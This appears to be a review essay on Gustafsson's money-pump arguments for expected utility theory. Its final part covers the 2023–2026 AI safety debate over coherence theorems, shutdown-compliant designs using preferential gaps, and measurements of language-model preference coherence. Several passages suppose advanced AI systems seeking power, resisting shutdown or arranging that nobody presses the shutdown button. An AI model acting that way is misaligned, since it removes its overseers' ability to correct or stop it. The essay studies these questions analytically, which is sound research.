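Gustafsson begins with someone who prefers A to B but prefers a lottery between B and C to the same lottery with A in place of B. This person starts with the lottery between B and C. The exploiter offers to leave them alone for a small payment. If they refuse, the exploiter waits for the lottery's outcome and, if it is B, offers A in exchange. They would accept A, so refusing to pay amounts to choosing the lottery between A and C. They would rather keep the lottery between B and C, even minus the small payment, so they pay.

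This establishes a weak form of independence, on which someone who prefers A to B must not have the opposite preference between the lotteries. They may still be indifferent between the lotteries or have a preferential gap between them. The weak form is not enough to derive expected utility theory, but the strong form, which requires them to strictly prefer the lottery with A, is enough. To reach the strong form, Gustafsson uses completeness to exclude the gap. To exclude indifference, he takes a souring of A, A⁻, that the agent still prefers to B. Replacing A with A⁻ makes the lottery with A worse. Since the agent was indifferent between the original lotteries, by transitivity they now prefer the lottery with B to the one with A⁻. But they also prefer A⁻ to B, so they violate the weak form and can be money-pumped as before.

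Johanna Thoma argues in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) that instrumental rationality, the rationality of taking the means to one's ends, is more permissive than expected utility theory. In her view, pumps of this kind rely on two standards that no single account of an agent's ends makes binding. Backward induction makes sense if the agent's end at each moment is to get whichever prospect they prefer at that moment, whereas blaming the agent for missing something available at the outset makes sense if their preferences at the outset define their ends. Gustafsson replies that an agent can be subject to both standards, that the two never conflict for someone who follows expected utility theory, and that anyone forced to break one of them is irrational, which is what he wanted to show. This reply is persuasive only if both standards are binding, and showing that expected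 utility maximizers can satisfy both does not provide an account of ends that makes them so.

### Why continuity gets only a near miss

Gustafsson illustrates a violation of continuity with someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. This person prefers one candy bar for sure to a lottery that will almost certainly give them two bars and will otherwise kill them. If they hold the lottery and also prefer two bars less a dollar to one bar, they will pay a dollar to exchange the lottery for two bars for sure, whether the chance of death is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. In the opposite violation, the agent prefers any chance of the best outcome to a middling outcome for sure, and will pay a fixed sum for a vanishingly small chance of the best outcome.

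Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument" because the agent does get something for the dollar, namely a tiny chance that the exploiter will have to hand over something valuable. No other scheme would remove that chance. An agent could rank the outcomes completely and transitively, always pick the prospect with the lower chance of the worst outcome, and look at the next-worst outcome only to break ties. This agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and nobody can pump them into a sure loss.

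The argument therefore needs a new principle, that it is irrational to pay someone a fixed sum when there is only an arbitrarily small chance that they will have to give anything up in return. Gustafsson grants that this may be less plausible than the principle of unexploitability. He supports it by pointing out that someone who cares infinitely more about one outcome than another would pay any finite amount for a minuscule change in the odds, which seems fanatical. He also admits that infinite differences in preference may justify such behavior, and limits his claim to agents who have no rationally allowed differences of that kind. But disagreement about continuity is mostly about whether rationality allows such differences.

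### What depends on completeness

| Requirement | Relies on completeness | Relies on other axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclicity (no loop of strict preferences) | No | None |
| Strong acyclicity (no loop of "at least as preferred" that contains a strict preference) | No | None |
| Weak independence | No | None |
| Weak independence for constant outcomes (excludes Allais preferences) | No | None |
| Transitivity | Yes | None |
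| Strong independence | Yes | Transitivity |
| Continuity | Yes | Transitivity, strong independence |

Strong acyclicity is enough to rule out the coffee drinker's preferences, and both arguments for transitivity also support strong acyclicity, for loops of any length. Transitivity also forbids a gap between the two ends of a chain, and the book's only basis for excluding such a gap is completeness. If the Precaution Money Pump fails, the book has no argument for transitivity, strong independence or continuity, although its pumps still work against agents with gaps who have looped or Allais preferences.

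### Keeping to a plan

Every money pump in the book assumes separability, so an agent who adopts a plan at the start and keeps to it could escape them all. Gustafsson thinks this response loses its appeal once someone specifies how such a resolute agent keeps to the plan. He distinguishes six accounts of how the agent does this. The "conservative" account threatens only the arguments that use the precaution rule or something like it.

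On the simplest account, the agent acts against their preference, for example by keeping A instead of taking C at the last node of the Upfront Money Pump. David Gauthier defended this by arguing that carrying out the plan still leaves the agent better off than if they had never adopted one. Gustafsson answers that this comparison is no longer relevant at the last node, where the agent could abandon the plan and get something they prefer. He thinks it is irrational to choose against a preference that already reflects everything the agent cares about. Chrisoula Andreou denies this. As Thoma (2024) describes her view in *Preferences*, disorderly preferences can be rationally permissible, and rationality may require agents to choose against them to avoid defeating their own ends. Money pumps can't settle this disagreement about what preferences are for.

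Two other accounts change the situation so that the temptation disappears. In the first, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so they no longer want C at the last node. Gustafsson counts this as a victory for the argument, because the agent escapes by giving up the preferences under attack. In the second, adopting the plan makes it impossible to depart from it, so the agent is like Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast. Gustafsson finds it implausible that planning alone could have this effect. If it could, tying oneself down would be an extra option that the original problem doesn't contain, and an exploiter could attach a cost to it. These replies seem right, since each account describes an agent with different preferences or in a different decision problem.

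Another suggestion is that the agent has a second-order preference for being steadfast, which outweighs their ordinary preference for C. Gustafsson replies that the axioms apply to the agent's overall preferences, which already include anything they care about. The suggestion then becomes the last of the five, that the agent cares about keeping to the plan or about not being pumped. In that case, "A, having kept to my plan" and "C, having abandoned it" are different outcomes from plain A and plain C, and the agent may prefer the first to the second. An agent with that preference violates no preference by keeping to the plan, and the pump may not be possible with outcomes described this way.

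Here Gustafsson has to say that caring about such things for their own sake is irrational. He argues that merely having made a plan gives no reason to follow it, and that the lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. This is his weakest reply. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent has lost nothing when the exploiter first asks for money. Gustafsson answers that an agent who cares only about not being pumped can foresee that they would give up A later, because once they have refused to pay there is no pump left to avoid. He concludes that they should treat A as "a cost that will be sunk". But the sunk-cost fallacy means letting past losses govern present choices, and an agent who refuses to pay an exploiter is not doing that.

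The reply also requires a view about what people may rationally want, which Gustafsson acknowledges is a departure from purely formal decision theory. Elsewhere he allows history to matter. In an example from Mark Machina, a mother with one treat and two children prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child herself, and after the toss she still wants the winner to have the treat. Gustafsson accepts her preference as rational because a fair distribution is a different outcome from an unfair one. But if she may rationally care how a child came to get the treat, he needs more than an appeal to sunk costs to show that nobody may rationally care about having kept to a plan. His rule for telling outcomes apart relies on the same judgment about what people may rationally want, so the weakness also affects his money pumps against cyclic preferences.

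Other critics object that money-pump arguments prove too much, because an exploiter could offer ever larger sums in an endless series and then demand all the money back, plus a fee, from anyone who accepted every offer. Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require accepting every offer, since an agent who foresaw doing so would refuse the first. The agent must still pass up a sure gain at some point, so Gustafsson treats only exploitation, not every missed gain, as a sign of irrationality.

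## Must capable AI systems maximize expected utility? The dispute from 2023 to 2026

Writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. The argument goes back at least to Steve Omohundro, who claimed in 2007 that an agent must maximize expected utility or else have "vulnerabilities" that waste its resources. It usually has two premises. The first is that there are theorems, which these writers call coherence theorems, showing that any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies. If both premises are true, such systems will be representable as maximizing expected utility. Many writers add that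 such systems will probably seek power and resist being shut down.

In February 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no such theorems exist. He went through the ones that people usually cite:

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility | Does not mention dominated strategies |
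| Dutch book theorems | Agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Constrains beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all circumstances | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

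Thornley also argued that Omohundro's own derivation overlooks completeness and continuity, and mistakes the absence of loops for transitivity.

Part of this dispute is over what counts as a coherence theorem. The term could cover an easily proved result: if an agent puts a price on every possible exchange, and nobody can profit by leading it through a circle of trades, its strict preferences are transitive. But the proof assumes completeness, the axiom that Thornley doubts, because an agent with a single price for every exchange already has complete preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays helped to spread the argument, proposed to fill the gap in the complete class theorem with a money pump. Whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helps to close a loop, and the agent would have no reason to object. Thornley replied that the agent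 might have a reason if it considered what it had already turned down.

### A requirement and a prediction

Gustafsson's book supplies money-pump arguments that the theorems lack, but it concludes that rationality requires the axioms, while the argument about AI depends on the prediction that advanced systems will satisfy them. Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which the agent would have to pay. The prediction requires something that would change the agent's preferences, such as losses that the system notices or that training penalizes. Suppose an agent breaks the precaution rule but always ends up with the unsoured apple or the orange. It may be irrational by Gustafsson's standards, but neither the agent nor its developers have a loss to correct.

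The fact that a system can be represented as a maximizer also implies less than proponents of the argument suggest. A trading program could assign utility 1 to copying a profit-maximizing trader when the trade is legal and to doing nothing when it is not, and 0 to everything else. It would maximize expected utility and obey the law. Bales similarly suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that a formal model of how a system decides sometimes matters less than what goals, if any, the system is likely to develop.

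### Thornley's policy in the Precaution Money Pump

Under Thornley's policy, an agent with preferential gaps never chooses an option that it prefers less than one it has already turned down, which is enough to avoid the two-step pump. The policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it uses backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. It would have done so only if it did not prefer X to both. Now suppose the policy rules out Y because the agent prefers X to Y, and the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, the agent also prefers X to Z, so it would not have turned down X.

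In the Precaution Money Pump, an agent that refuses to pay at node 1 has turned down the apple minus a dollar (A⁻), so it will not take the apple minus two dollars (A⁼) at node 2. At node 3, it may take the orange (B). If it turns down B, it therefore rejects B⁻ at node 4 and keeps A. Either way, it pays nothing.

As worded, though, the policy still allows the agent to pay at node 1, because it hasn't turned anything down by then. If it expects to take B at node 3, it is in effect choosing between A⁻ and B, and it has no preference between them. Thornley closed this loophole with a broader rule, called Caprice, in a reply to Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). The rule treats an agent with preference gaps as having several utility functions. The agent must not make a series of trades if another available series has a result that is at least as good by all of these functions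 and better by at least one. This excludes A⁻ whenever A is available.

The broader version of Gustafsson's own precaution rule has the same effect. Once B⁻ is ruled out at node 4, continuing at node 1 can lead only to A or B. Neither is worse than A⁻, and A is better, so paying is now irrational by the same reasoning that previously led the agent to pay.

### Where the two sides part

Gustafsson considers an escape of this kind, which he calls the Conservative Approach. An agent follows the plan it has adopted unless it prefers to depart from it. He grants that the argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this approach, but he denies that rationality requires it. Suppose the agent planned to end up with A and has reached node 4. When it made the plan, it did not prefer A to B⁻. Presumably it rejected the plan leading to B⁻ only because it could have had B instead. B is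 no longer available, so that reason no longer applies and taking B⁻ is not irrational. Taking B⁻ would make the earlier refusal of B look irrational, but Gustafsson thinks this does not affect what is rational at node 4.

Both sides can agree that the agent has no preference between A and B⁻ at node 4, that it may take A, and that it then pays nothing. They disagree about whether a past refusal of B can count against B⁻. Gustafsson's argument works only if it cannot, because his precaution rule guards against every later choice that would not be irrational, even one the agent is certain it will not make. But Thornley has the better argument on the prediction about AI, which depends on what the system will actually choose. If developers build a system that reliably rejects B⁻, it avoids the loss whether or not rationality requires the rejection.

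The precaution rule is also hard to accept for an agent that cannot compare apples and oranges. At node 3, the rule requires the agent to take the orange because continuing might lead to a slightly worse orange, however unlikely that is. If the agent were indifferent between the fruits, that small risk could reasonably decide the choice. But if the agent has a preferential gap between them, such a small difference is not supposed to be enough to decide it.

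### Petersen's choice rule

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) developed a more general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent discards any plan still open to it that it prefers less than another, along with any plan that it ranks equally with a discarded one. From the rest, it may pick any plan that was not strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. In the Precaution Money Pump, only the plans leading to A and B are acceptable at the start. At node 4, A and B⁻ both pass the first test, but B⁻ was worse than B, which was available earlier, so the agent takes A. The backward-looking condition only narrows the choice among plans that pass the first test, so it never requires the agent to choose against a preference.

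Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never adopts a plan that is strictly worse than another available one. The agent's preferences need not be complete or even transitive, as long as no loop of "at least as preferred" contains a strict preference. The result holds both for agents who use backward induction and for agents who pick an acceptable plan at each point without predicting whether they will keep to it. When chance events are involved, only the proof for the second kind of agent needs the further assumption that an event's probability does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen assumes throughout that the agent has precise probabilities.

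Petersen also shows that even a short-sighted agent cannot be forced into a loss when no chance events are involved. This does not refute Gustafsson's claim that the Precaution Money Pump is forcing, because the two define forcing differently. For Petersen, an agent is forced only if its strict preferences leave it no alternative, whereas Gustafsson also counts what the precaution rule requires. The theorem shows that agents with gaps in their preferences can consistently avoid losses, but it does not settle whether doing so would be rational.

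### A coin toss that past refusals cannot handle

Chance makes Thornley's original policy inadequate. Suppose a fair coin determines what an agent will be offered, and the agent has a gap between the two options in each row:

| Coin | Options |
|---|---|
| Heads | A or B⁻ |
| Tails | B or A⁻ |

If the agent takes B⁻ on heads and A⁻ on tails, it has an even chance of A⁻ or B⁻ when it could have had an even chance of A or B. Over a hundred tosses, it would end up with about as many apples and oranges as it could have had, but a hundred dollars less. Yet it never breaks the policy, because it takes B⁻ on heads without having turned down B, and A⁻ on tails without having turned down A.

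Petersen's rule excludes this plan, as does Caprice if we treat a plan's result as a lottery. If the gaps carry over to lotteries, three plans remain: take the unsoured fruit each time, always take the apple (A or A⁻), or always take the orange (B⁻ or B). But to keep to one of these plans, the agent must do more than remember past refusals. After heads, whether B⁻ is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done on tails. Anyone who accepts decision-tree separability will find this dependence harder to justify than Thornley's policy.

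Each of the three remaining plans fits some complete ranking. Always taking the apple fits a ranking that puts even the soured apple above the orange, and always taking the orange fits one that puts even the soured orange above the apple. Taking the unsoured fruit each time fits a ranking on which the two fruits are equally good. The excluded plan fits no ranking, because the soured orange would have to be at least as good as the apple, and the soured apple at least as good as the orange. So in this problem, an agent that avoids the loss acts as if it had decided in advance how to trade apples against oranges.

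### Settling trade-offs in advance

Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with gaps generally have an incentive to do this. In their example, two friends share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is John's least favorite and David's favorite. John therefore vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

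Before any offers arrive, the two friends could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. They can choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as they would without the contract. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni, which both prefer, instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell claim that a similar contract is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. By their reasoning, only utility maximizers have no such improvements left to make. They present the argument as intuitive rather than rigorous, and note that the friends in their example look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

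Thornley replied that the friends miss out only because they judge each swap in isolation. If they looked ahead, they would accept anchovy in order to reach pepperoni, and if they couldn't, they would not know what they had missed and would feel no pressure to change. Thornley accepts that completing an agent's preferences can help when a farsighted designer or a training process shapes a short-sighted agent, but only if some situations are more likely than others. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, choosing A is a mistake because B would have led to an improved A. In the other, choosing B is a mistake because A would have led to an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is.

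Wentworth answered that foresight isn't enough, because real agents don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley responded by treating uncertain offers as lotteries and comparing those. A later objection was that the agent should still avoid an option if the alternative would be better in at least one case and either better or incomparable in all the others. But this principle leads to a loop. Let A⁺ and B⁺ be the fruits with an extra dollar. By the principle, B beats a coin flip between B⁻ and A⁺, which beats A, which beats a coin flip between A⁻ and B⁺, which beats B.

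Thornley is right to reject this principle, but the coin-toss example in the table does not depend on it. The soured and unsoured plans give the same chances of an apple and an orange, and differ only by a dollar. Even an agent that knows the whole setup will end up with a soured fruit half the time if it picks at random after the toss. It would do better to settle its choices beforehand. Chance therefore creates some pressure in the direction that Wentworth and Lorell describe, though this pressure favors no particular trade-off and applies only to offers the agent can foresee.

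### Whether the gaps disappear

Refusals could also close gaps without any chance events. In the Precaution Money Pump, an agent that has refused B always takes A over B⁻, as if it preferred A. After enough refusals, it might behave as if it had no gaps left. Petersen calls this trammelling. Thornley agreed that his own rule has this tendency, but replied that the agent's preferences become complete only once it has faced a wide enough range of options, which could take a very long time or never happen.

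For problems an agent can foresee, Petersen distinguishes between what the agent chooses and what it could acceptably have chosen. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but this does not mean it prefers hay. Offered A, A⁺ and B, an agent might take B today and A⁺ tomorrow, which would be strange if it preferred B.

Petersen offers proofs about options the agent did not foresee. The agent's choice among acceptable prospects remains open if the set of available prospects stays the same, but past choices can narrow it if new prospects appear. However, if preference and comparability are both transitive and no chance events occur, the choice stays open among at least as many prospects as there are groups of mutually comparable options. For example, if all apples are comparable with each other, and all oranges with each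 other, but no apple with any orange, at least two prospects stay open. Petersen did not cover unforeseen options combined with chance.

Wentworth objected that this merely moves the trammelling to the start. The agent picks one acceptable plan and from then on acts as if it had the complete preferences that fit the plan, as happens in the coin toss. Petersen's distinction matters when the agent faces the same problem again with no plan covering both occasions, since it may then choose differently. But if an agent treats its whole future as a single foreseen problem, an observer may be unable to tell it from a utility maximizer.

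The dispute matters in practice because Thornley wants to use gaps to build AI systems that people can shut down. In his proposal, the system has a gap between any two courses of events in which shutdown comes at different times, so it has no reason to give anything up to make shutdown more or less likely. Wentworth worried that such a system might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then work to make sure that nobody does. Petersen agreed that gaps alone would not prevent this, but pointed out that Thornley's proposal places further conditions on how the system chooses. Thornley thought in 2023 that the usual training methods might make gaps hard to produce, but he denied that coherence arguments were an obstacle.

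Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, address shutdown by giving up continuity instead. They give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the system's task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh it.

### Preferences measured in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured how coherent the preferences of language models are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often a model chose each one. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome x has an average utility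 μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

To look for violations of transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability that a model's preferences among them formed a loop. This probability was below 1% in the largest models. If a model settled each pair by a coin flip, a quarter of the sets would contain a loop, so the result is strong evidence that the models' answers are far from random. It fits the prediction that more capable systems have fewer looped preferences, but it covers only the preferences they state when asked and does not show that the same ordering guides what they do as agents.

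The evidence on completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues used a model's average confidence as a proxy for completeness, and found that more capable models favored one option more decisively and answered more consistently when the wording changed. But a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report that it has no preference. Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result about people, whose choices developers use to train language models. A person who must choose between incomparable options may choose differently the next time, and will then look irrational to a system learning from those choices.

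To tell whether an even split reflects indifference or a preferential gap, researchers would have to make one of the outcomes slightly worse. Even then, a gap and noisy indifference could produce almost the same answers, because the statistical model also predicts a nearly even split after a small change if the variances are large.
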